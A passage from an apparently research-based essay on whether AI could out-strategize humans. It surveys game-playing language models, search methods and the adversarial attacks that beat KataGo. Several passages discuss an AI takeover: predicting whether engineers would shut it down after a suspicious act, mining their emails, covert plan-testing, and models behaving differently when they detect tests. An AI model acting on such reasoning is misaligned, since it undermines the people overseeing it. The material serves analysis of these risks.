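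A model can therefore predict its opponent's move correctly and still fail to use the prediction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports similar gaps in three open models. The models' internal estimates of an opponent don't fully reflect the moves they have seen, and their own moves don't fully reflect those estimates. Models that reason before answering may narrow the second gap, since they can write out a prediction without a researcher telling them to.

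### Adapting to an opponent or playing a fixed style

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Most began with 24 players, two copies each of two language models and ten classic programs. The programs included Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, and Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. After each of five phases, successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out.

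The models were given the probability *e* that a match would end after each round. Against Grim Trigger, a player who always cooperates can expect 3/*e* points and a player who always defects can expect 4 + 1/*e*, so cooperation is better if *e* is below one half.

| Chance of ending | Expected points, always cooperating | Expected points, always defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
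|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

The expected points ignore a limit of 30 rounds, which few matches reached. In the tournament with the shortest matches, Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places and GPT-4o mini with none. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models have distinct "strategic fingerprints". They describe Gemini as ruthless and flexible, and OpenAI's models as trusting and comparatively rigid.

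Each tournament ran only once, and Gemini mainly adapted to the rules here. When three in four matches end after a single round, a player has almost no time to learn about the opponent. The longer matches provide better evidence of adaptation to opponents. After an opponent had exploited it, Gemini cooperated on the next move 3.4 percent of the time in the ordinary 10 percent tournament, and 11 percent of the time when the researchers kept adding a player that moved at random. Forgiving a random player makes some sense, because one defection doesn't mean it will defect again.

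The models also wrote explanations of their moves, and about three quarters of a sample of these explanations discussed the opponent's likely behaviour. This figure depends on what counts as modelling an opponent. Of the two language models that classified the explanations, one counted only explicit hypotheses, such as that the opponent was playing Tit for Tat, while the other counted any reaction to the opponent's past moves.

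A much simpler program did at least as well as the language models in six of the seven tournaments, though it died out in the one with the shortest matches. It assigned probabilities to four possible strategies, updated them with Bayes' rule after every move, and played the best response to the most likely one. In the 10 percent tournament with the newer models, it grew from two copies to seven, while Gemini stayed at two and GPT-4o mini reached three. The program had an advantage because its list included several strategies its opponents used, whereas a person could use many strategies that aren't on such a short list.

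*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that Fontana and colleagues found Llama 3 uncooperative and exploitative in 100-round games unless its opponent always cooperated. In a game from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model did nearly the opposite, and its probability of defecting rose sharply once it concluded that its opponent always cooperated. The researchers had hidden the name of the game and tracked the model's estimate of its opponent after each sentence of its reasoning. Defecting earns the most points against an opponent that always cooperates, because that opponent never retaliates.

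*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models directly with people. 411 people had played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, played the same programs. A win scored 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Random play, the equilibrium strategy, earns about 0.67 points per round. Some of the programs followed a simple rule 90 percent of the time, so a player who worked out the rule could average at least 2.6.

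The strongest models won more often than people did. To find out why, the researchers used an AI system to search for short programs that reproduced each player's choices. The best program for Gemini kept a more detailed model of the opponent than the best one for people, though a program that reproduces a player's choices may not work the way the player does. All of the paper's authors worked for Google. The language models still had trouble against opponent programs that learned to predict their moves. The models played at level 1, which means they countered the move they expected without allowing for an opponent that was doing the same.

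Xie and colleagues focus on opponents of this kind. In their version of hide-and-seek, the most demanding of the main opponents models how another player learns. A player who chose by coin flip for 50 rounds would average zero against it. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, averaged −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider. The 72-billion-parameter version did worse, averaging −13.0 and −16.1. A larger model may find patterns more readily and follow them more consistently, which would make it easier to predict, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

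Their tests of GPT-5.4 distinguish reasoning deeply about an opponent from modelling it accurately. When given the opponent's exact rules, GPT-5.4 calculated the probability of the opponent's next move to within 0.001 in 96 percent of cases, even though the rules involved reasoning about another player's reasoning. When it had to infer the opponent's beliefs from past moves, its estimates were less accurate than always answering 0.5. When the researchers told it what the opponent believed, it chose the best action in 96 percent of decisions, up from 67 percent. The first and last of these tests covered only 54 decisions each. GPT-5.4 is also no longer the strongest model, so the gap between the two abilities may have narrowed.

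Training can produce skill that works only against certain opponents. One model in the study, trained by reinforcement learning, averaged +38.3 as seeker against a program that repeats a winning move and switches after a loss. It averaged +1.0 against the demanding opponent and −8.6 against GPT-5.4.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents which infer each other's strategies and plan for later rounds will eventually play close to an equilibrium. Hide-and-seek results suggest that inferring strategies is the hard part. Current models can respond to the rules and exploit an opponent's simple habits, but are unreliable when that opponent is also learning about them.

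### Rewording a familiar game

A model that has only memorized what textbooks say about the prisoner's dilemma should do worse when the same game is told with a different story. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives two wordings with identical payoffs and the same instruction to maximize points, so a player who cared only about points would treat them alike. The first names the game and offers the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect". The second leaves out the name and offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain.

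Some early models played games differently depending on the story used to present them. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2023 study by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari, who presented games in settings such as diplomatic relations or dealings between casual friends. GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the setting and showed little abstract reasoning about the game, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 showed more abstract reasoning.

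GPT-4's behavior in Akata and colleagues' games was harder to change. In the prisoner's dilemma, it never cooperated again with a program that defected once and then always cooperated. The researchers changed the order and names of the choices, replaced points with dollars or coins, and described the game as a cooking competition or a joint project. In nearly every version, GPT-4 still did not resume cooperating. But it did when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* still found the same gaps after rewording a game as a chief executive's decision.

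A model can have good reason to change its prediction when the story around a game changes. Friends and rival governments behave differently, so the setting is evidence about what the opponent will do. People also react to a game's name. In an experiment that Varda Liberman and colleagues published in 2004, about two thirds of participants cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when the researchers called it the Community Game, and about one third did when they called it the Wall Street Game. A model that ignored the name would have predicted those players' choices badly. A model's predictions should cause concern if they change with details that carry no information about the opponent, such as the order of the choices.

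### Whether people would be predictable to a much more intelligent agent

Bostrom's scenario includes a machine that can foresee how engineers will react to a malfunction. Nobody can test a machine that intelligent, but the experiments show what it could base its predictions on.

People are more predictable than they need to be. In rock-paper-scissors, they tend to open with rock, and many repeat a winning move and change a losing one. They are also predictable in how they learn, so an opponent that changes its behaviour can still be predictable. In a guessing game, Nagel tested a simple rule that people who had guessed too far below the previous average would go less far below it next time, and people who had not gone far enough would go further. The rule correctly predicted the direction of 73 percent of the changes, compared with 58 percent for a rule that everyone would go further.

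Even a very intelligent predictor can't do better than chance against an opponent who chooses at random. People are bad at inventing random sequences, but they can roll dice. In hide-and-seek, a clever seeker will find a hider who does this no more often, on average, than a seeker who guesses. Randomizing works best when the options are about equally good, as when a security service schedules its patrols. Many important choices, such as whether a government should pay its soldiers, have one option that is clearly better, and anyone who understands the situation can predict them.

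Concealed information limits prediction in a different way. Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger and a program that always cooperates behave identically until somebody defects, so a player cannot distinguish them by analysing an unbroken record of cooperation. The player can find out by defecting, but Grim Trigger would then defect for the rest of the match. Gemini repeatedly tried defecting, and it did badly against Grim Trigger in the longer matches. An AI trying to predict whether an engineer would shut it down after one suspicious act would face the same difficulty. It might find indirect evidence in the engineer's emails or in how similar people have behaved, so concealment protects people only as far as they can keep the relevant facts hidden.

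People may also change their behaviour once they know that somebody is predicting them. Suppose a forecaster in the guessing contest correctly expects an average of 36.7 and announces that 24.5 will win. If everyone believes this and chooses 24.5, two thirds of the average falls to 16.3, so the forecast is wrong, although it would have been right if kept secret. Past behaviour is also a poor guide after people have learned from it. By the fourth round of Nagel's experiment, the ideal number was between about 2 and 11, depending on the group, so 24.5 would have been far too high. A more intelligent forecaster might anticipate these reactions too, but it would have fewer examples to learn from if people had never faced such a forecaster.

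A very intelligent agent would probably predict a person's ordinary choices better than a human could, particularly if it had detailed records of that person. Its advantage would be smaller if the person randomized their choices, kept decisive facts secret or faced a situation unlike any in the records.

Developers can also predict what an AI will do. They can put copies of a model into thousands of invented situations and record its behavior, which an AI can't do with an engineer. GPT-4o mini's habit of cooperating would have been easy to discover this way. The method is less useful against a model that can detect the tests, because it may behave differently in them.

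## Searching for a plan

Even a planner that predicts its opponent perfectly needs search to find and compare good plans. Machines became superhuman at search in board games long before they could forecast as well as people, because a program can try thousands or millions of continuations before choosing a move. How much this matters for a takeover depends on how well the skill would transfer outside games.

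### Minimax

Minimax is the classic way to search a game in which two players take turns and can see the whole position. The program assumes that the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the program:

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_b V(s_{ab})$$

Here *a* is the program's move, *b* is the reply, and *s*ₐᵦ is the position that results.

Suppose move A leads to a position worth 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the opponent's reply, and move B leads to one worth 0.6 or 0.5. A is better on average, but minimax chooses B because it guarantees at least 0.5. Alpha-beta pruning always gets the same result as minimax with less computation. If the program has already examined B and then finds the reply that holds A to 0.3, it can skip every other reply to A.

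A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering 30⁶, or about 729 million, sequences. Even with pruning, a program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and estimates who is winning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the chess program Stockfish made this estimate in 2016. Stockfish added up features that people had chosen, such as material and king safety, and examined 70 million positions a second.

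DeepMind's AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second and lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. It could manage with so few because a neural network directed its search to the most promising moves.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, called its prior, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. The program uses both in Monte Carlo tree search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out the procedure for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. It repeats four steps:

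- Select: starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
- Expand: it adds that position and its legal moves to the tree.
- Evaluate: the network estimates the position's value and gives each move a prior.
- Back up: the program goes back along the path, adds one visit to each move on it, and updates each move's value, which is the average of all the evaluations that followed from it.

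The score used for selection is

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where *Q* is the move's value so far, *P* is its prior, *N* is its number of visits, and *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has made 16 visits. One move has a value of 0.5, a prior of 0.5 and 15 visits, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 4/16 = 0.625. Another has a value of 0.4, a prior of 0.3 and one visit, so it scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 1.0. The program tries the second move next, although it looks worse, because it knows so little about it.

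If that visit returns an evaluation of 0.2, the move's average falls to 0.3 and its score to 0.71, which is still higher than the other move's score. If the next visit returns 0, the score falls to 0.52 and the program goes back to the other move. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

The program chooses the opponent's moves by the same rule, from the opponent's point of view, so it models the opponent as a copy of itself. This works well in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an opponent who plays worse than expected only helps the program.

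Search also trains the network. After each game of self-play, DeepMind's software adjusts the network so that its priors move closer to the search's choices and its values move closer to the actual result. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

### How much strength search adds

Researchers can measure how much search contributes by having the same network play with and without it. Silver and colleagues did this for Go. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues did it for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), where they also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open program based on AlphaZero. They measured playing strength in Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of the time.

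| Program | Game | Network alone | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

The gains aren't comparable between games because the Go and chess ratings are on different scales and the programs had different amounts of time. But even the smallest gain implies that Leela with search would score roughly 96 percent against the same network without it.

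A network can also learn the results of another program's search. Ruoss and colleagues trained one on 15.3 billion Stockfish evaluations, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days to produce. Without looking ahead, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. In a tournament among programs its rating was 2,299, well below the 2,711 of the Stockfish setting it had learned from. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network that also plays at grandmaster level without search. A system's speed is therefore a poor guide to how much planning went into its behaviour, since the planning may have happened during training.

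Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much computing power in search could be replaced by more in training. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Ten times as much computing power in training could replace about fifteen times as much in search. A program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the time.

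Jones points out that a very simple model gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with ten times the computing power then wins ten games in eleven. This would be a large advantage in a long contest, but a rather risky basis for a single attempt to seize power. Jones also found no sudden jumps in skill, although he warns that this may be because Hex is simple. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites later work that found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

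### Hidden information

These methods fail in poker, because the value of a position depends on what the players know and on how they would have played other hands. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm explain this with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a program moves first, in secret, and looks one step ahead. If it assumes that the opponent will randomize equally, rock, paper and scissors all look worth zero, so it may as well always play rock. An opponent who notices will always play paper. The program needs to find the right probabilities for its moves, but an ordinary tree search looks for a single best move.

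Counterfactual regret minimization finds these probabilities through self-play. After each practice hand, the program works out how much better it would have done with each alternative, and adds the difference to that alternative's "regret", *R*. In the basic version, it then chooses each action with probability

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{\max(R(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b), 0)}$$

Suppose the program plays rock and loses a point to paper. Paper would have tied, which is one point better, and scissors would have won, which is two points better. The program next plays paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time. Its opponent, a copy of itself, adapts too, so its choices keep shifting, but its average strategy approaches equal probabilities for all three moves. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average approaches an equilibrium.

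Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to visit. Libratus, the program that Brown and Sandholm (2017) built for it, first solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and similar bets. It used this solution, the "blueprint", early in a hand and worked out a more detailed strategy for the later rounds as it reached them. An opponent might have exploited a strategy that treated those rounds as a separate game, so Libratus looked for one that would leave the opponent no better off than under the blueprint, whatever cards the opponent held. A third component used the opponents' actual bets to find and fill gaps in the blueprint. Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands.

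Pluribus extended this to six players. When it looked ahead, it let each simulated player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. Considering several continuations made it harder to exploit. According to Facebook AI, which worked on the program, Pluribus won about $5 a hand against five professionals, counting each chip as a dollar. Computing its blueprint would have cost about $144 in rented computer time.

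With more than two players, an equilibrium no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, so Pluribus's success has been shown only by experiment. Pluribus also never adapted to its opponents' habits, so a program can be superhuman at bluffing without modelling the particular people it is bluffing. This is some evidence that search and opponent modelling are separable, at least in poker, where a player can do very well by being hard to exploit.

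### Learning the rules from experience

AlphaZero and Pluribus both used the exact rules of their games to simulate what would happen next. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learned a replacement for the rules. Its network turns a position into a list of numbers and predicts how the list would change after a simulated move. The list only has to let the network predict good moves, rewards and the eventual result, so it doesn't have to describe the board.

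MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its learned model still worked in searches 100 times longer than those it had trained on. In Atari games, however, searching beyond about 100 simulations per move did not improve its play, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

MuZero shows that a planner doesn't need to start with the rules of the game. But it learned from an enormous number of games, and the real game still supplied the legal moves at each turn and the final result. It also didn't handle hidden information.

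### What these successes rely on

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, the legal moves in each position and a way to score a finished game. Self-play also lets a program start again as many times as needed. Politics, business and war lack each of these to some extent.

**Known moves.** A Go player has at most 362 options on each turn, including passing. A government facing a general strike might negotiate, wait, call an election or do something no government has tried, so nobody can list all its options. A search will find the best option on its list, but the list may omit the best one available. It may also omit an opponent's move. When a professional poker player made a bet that wasn't on the list used by the program Libratus, the program added the bet and solved the rest of the hand again. This was possible because the rules of poker define every legal bet and its consequences.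 A company planning a price cut has no such rules to work from, and if it lists only the prices a rival might set in response, it will miss the possibility that the rival buys its main supplier.

**An accurate simulator.** Placing a stone in Go has one result, which the program can compute exactly. A simulator for a war would have to include morale, weather, supply and the decisions of many people, and small errors grow over long periods. If the simulator is wrong, better search can lead to a worse plan, as it did for the company that thought of plan A. If an army's war game overrates air power, a more thorough search will find plans that rely more heavily on air power.

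Tree search resets to the current position after each simulation. This is easy with a good simulator, but a planner without one has to learn from real attempts. The strongest version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million practice games. A country can't fight the same war twice, and even if it could, its opponent would remember the first attempt. The country also can't easily tell from a single war whether its plan was good or it was lucky. Businesses can experiment more. A shop chain can try different prices in different towns, but it can't try out a merger and then undo it.

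A search needs **a clear measure of winning**, and defining one caused some trouble even in Go. The usual scoring rules give no definite result if play stops before the players have settled who controls which territory, so DeepMind used a stricter set for self-play. A government at war may want territory, few casualties, loyal allies and re-election, and a search has to combine these in a single number. If planners use something easier to count, the search will maximize that instead. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, which gave units a reason to inflate the counts.

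An AI with one fixed goal wouldn't need to agree with anyone on what counts as success, but it would still have to judge partway through a plan whether it was ahead. AlphaZero's network learned to judge positions from millions of finished games, whereas an AI planning a takeover would have no comparable record of finished takeovers to learn from.

### Language models on planning problems

A language model can read a problem described in ordinary words and propose actions that no programmer listed, so it might be able to plan where game programs can't. Until recently, such models failed at even simple planning puzzles. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) that this has changed. They gave several models 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including stacking blocks, delivering goods and pushing boxes around a warehouse. The models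 couldn't use other software, and a separate program checked every plan.

| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, random strings replaced all the names of objects and actions, to test whether a model can work with unfamiliar rules or only with familiar words. Gemini still recognized four of the eight kinds of task from their structure, so it may have remembered something useful about them. But on the four it didn't recognize, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than it had with the original names. The strongest models' success in newly generated betting games also suggests they can handle rules they haven't seen.

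Several of the plans exceeded 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid one of 1,729 steps. But a long plan isn't necessarily hard to find. In block stacking, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built what the task required, a simple method that works for any number of blocks. The models did best on tasks with repetitive patterns. On a task about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

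The conventional planners also ran on a single processor core and often took seconds, while the models used far more computing power. Every task had complete rules, an exact goal and no opponent, so the results show planning ability under most of the conditions board games provide.

Models can plan with help from conventional software. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a system built around the formal language that conventional planning software takes as input. With this system, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four sets and more than 90 percent in the fourth, far more than it solved alone. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 percent with or without it. How much tools help with planning therefore varies a great deal between models of similar age.

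### Whether extended reasoning works as search

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and this resembles search when the model tries an idea, finds a flaw and tries another. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared how several early reasoning models solved the same mathematics problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking seemed to attempt a whole solution and then start again from the beginning, whereas a tree search would have gone back to one step and changed it.

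Search can find better reasoning than a model produces by default. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) explored alternatives to the default reasoning of five models and found some that were both shorter and more accurate for every model and set of problems. These alternatives were rare, and they became rarer as models got larger. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so they may be rarer still in the best current systems. A strong model may need less search because its first line of reasoning is usually good, as with the chess networks that play well without looking ahead.

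*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a limit that seems to conflict with the long plans reported by Corrêa and colleagues. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that involve putting items into a target order using a fixed set of operations. Breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of one operation, then every sequence of two, and so on, solves these puzzles in under a tenth of a second. The models reasoned for much longer and still failed. Small mistakes accumulated until their account of the puzzle no longer matched its real state. The paper concludes that the extended reasoning itself caused the failure.

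The two results may be compatible because a model can write a very long plan for stacking blocks by following a recipe, but a puzzle without an obvious recipe requires it to compare many branches and remember each one exactly. A tree search stores every position and visit count, while a language model has to track them in text, where it might make mistakes. Chess fits this explanation too. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) states that, as of April 2026, no language model was known to have reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words.

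Extended reasoning works as a rough kind of search, in which the model makes good first guesses but keeps poor track of the options it has considered. This weakness hardly matters when someone can state the rules precisely, because a model with access to a computer can run an ordinary search program. It matters more in politics or war, which nobody can reduce to such a program.

### Language models as simulator and evaluator

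A planner could instead keep the tree search and replace a game's rules and scoring with a language model that proposes moves, predicts the result of each one and judges how promising that result is. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) did this for board games. Its model could reliably track the board and choose good legal moves, and the researchers combined it both with an outside search program and with search that the model carried out in its own text.

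The argument for extending this to the real world starts from MuZero, which planned well with a model it had learned. Language models were trained on accounts of many negotiations, elections and wars, so they capture more about how people react than any set of rules does. The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. As in forecasting, the AI would only have to outperform its opponents.

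The main objection is that board games gave the model exact feedback on an enormous number of positions, and history doesn't provide that. In the Freeciv experiment, the models' forecasts 150 turns ahead were worse than chance, and a search that relied on the models would have used those forecasts to compare plans. Even in Go, researchers have found positions that superhuman programs badly misjudge.

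Search also makes an evaluator's errors more harmful, because the plan that looks best is often one the evaluator has overrated. Suppose the true values of 100 plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator's errors are independent and also normal. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimated value.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Average estimate for the chosen plan | Its average true value |
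|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

Search still helps in every row, since a plan picked at random would be worth 0 on average. But when the errors are large, the planner gets about a tenth of what it expects, so it may take a risk it would have refused with accurate estimates. Averaging several evaluations of each plan reduces independent errors, but not an error the model makes every time, such as overestimating how loyal a minister is.

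A planner can guard against this by using search to produce a short list of plans and then testing each plan's assumptions in the real world. A company can do this openly, for example by offering a product in one city first, but an AI in Bostrom's covert preparation phase would risk exposure with every test.

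## Weaknesses found in superhuman Go and real-time strategy programs

A program can beat the best humans and still lose repeatedly to a much weaker opponent that has found a flaw in it. Researchers have shown this most clearly in Go, the kind of game where self-play and tree search work best. This matters for strategizing because opponents in business or war deliberately look for flaws, so a strategist's average results may be a poor guide to how it would do against the opponent best prepared to beat it.

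### Exploitability

A player's exploitability is how much it loses, relative to optimal play, to the opponent best suited to beat it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v$$

Here π is the player's strategy, *u*(σ, π) is what an opponent using strategy σ earns on average against it, and *v* is what the opponent would earn if both sides played optimally.

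In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, *v* is zero. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

The best opponent always plays paper, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 a game. A player who chooses all three moves equally often has an exploitability of zero.

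A program's win rate is an average over the opponents it meets, while its exploitability depends only on the opponent that does best against it. Suppose a program always loses to one unusual opening but beats everyone who doesn't use it. If one opponent in 1,000 uses this opening, the program wins 99.9 percent of its games, and its few losses look like bad luck. Its exploitability is still 1, the highest possible value in an evenly balanced game.

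Go has too many possible positions, roughly 10¹⁷², for anyone to calculate a program's exploitability. Researchers can instead train a second program to attack the first. The victim's exploitability is at least as high as the attacker's average gain, though a better attacker might succeed where this one fails.

### The attack on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker started as a random neural network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

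AlphaZero's search models the opponent as a copy of itself. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required "gray-box" access: the researchers could run the network on any position, but the attack didn't use its internal weights. An attacker that loses every game learns little, so the researchers trained it first against old, weak versions of KataGo, then against newer ones, and then let KataGo search more and more.

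The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It left a few stones scattered in territory that KataGo seemed to control. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for that territory while the stones were there, but it passed anyway. The attacker then passed too and won. This worked in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers easily stopped the attack by adding a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

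They then trained a second attacker against the version with the new rule, and it found a more serious flaw. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The second attacker makes a small group and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones. Then it surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays elsewhere when it should be saving the ring, and loses the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and this estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

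More search made KataGo harder to beat, but not safe:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human in ordinary play. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker used only 600 visits, and searching further didn't help it. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

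The attacker is bad enough at Go that amateurs beat it, although it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned the method from the attacker's games and then used it without computer help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way.

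David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network learned a way of counting liberties that works when a group branches like a tree but fails when the group forms a loop. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay that explains how to carry out the attack, questions whether this fully explains the failure, because KataGo can solve simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the attack, Wu adds that rings are rare in self-play and vary enormously in size, in whether the group inside is safe or doomed, and in how many liberties each group has. Lessons from ordinary fights don't seem to carry over to these positions.

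The essay's title is too strong if "superhuman" means better than the best humans under stated conditions. KataGo is superhuman against people who play ordinary Go, but not against people who know about its ring weakness.

### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested three defences.

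The first defence was to add examples of the attack to KataGo's training. From December 2022, its developers started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program using a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and this might make a large ring hard to recognize.

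All three failed against newly trained attackers.

| Defence | How the new attacker won | Win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples (December 2023 network) | A "gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Examples (December 2023 network) | A ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Examples (May 2024 network) | A larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | A ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
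| Nine-round arms race | A long ring, found by a separate attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Transformer | A ring in a crowded position | 78% | 65,536 |

The gift attack exploits a new kind of mistake. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions were the same under every version of the rule. The network had apparently learned to ignore the rule because it affects so few positions.

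The new attacks took little computing power compared with KataGo's training. The gift attacker used about 6 percent as much, and the separate attacker in the arms race used less than 5 percent. The original attacker, which loses to amateurs and had never played the transformer, won 2.5 percent of its games against it at 512 visits. Because a different network had the same flaw, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause. A program that only plays an equal with the same habits is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

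The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker won only 4 percent of games once its victim searched 4,096 positions per move. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 percent at 4,096 visits to 27 percent at 65,536. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program trained against enough attacks might be safe. They also suggest two approaches they didn't test: training against a varied population of opponents, and letting the defender keep learning while it is under attack.

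### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Later work has reduced the weakness but hasn't shown that it is gone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, published in 2025, describes a network that alternates transformer layers with the older kind. The mixed network played better overall, and an attacking program's success rate fell from 70 percent to 24 percent. However, KataGo's earlier networks also did well against known attackers and then lost to new ones, so the harder test is to train a new attacker against the mixed network.

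KataGo's developers released their first official transformer models in July 2026 and began using them for self-play that August. They describe the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. But KataGo's ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, which is a poor way to find a flaw the networks may all share.

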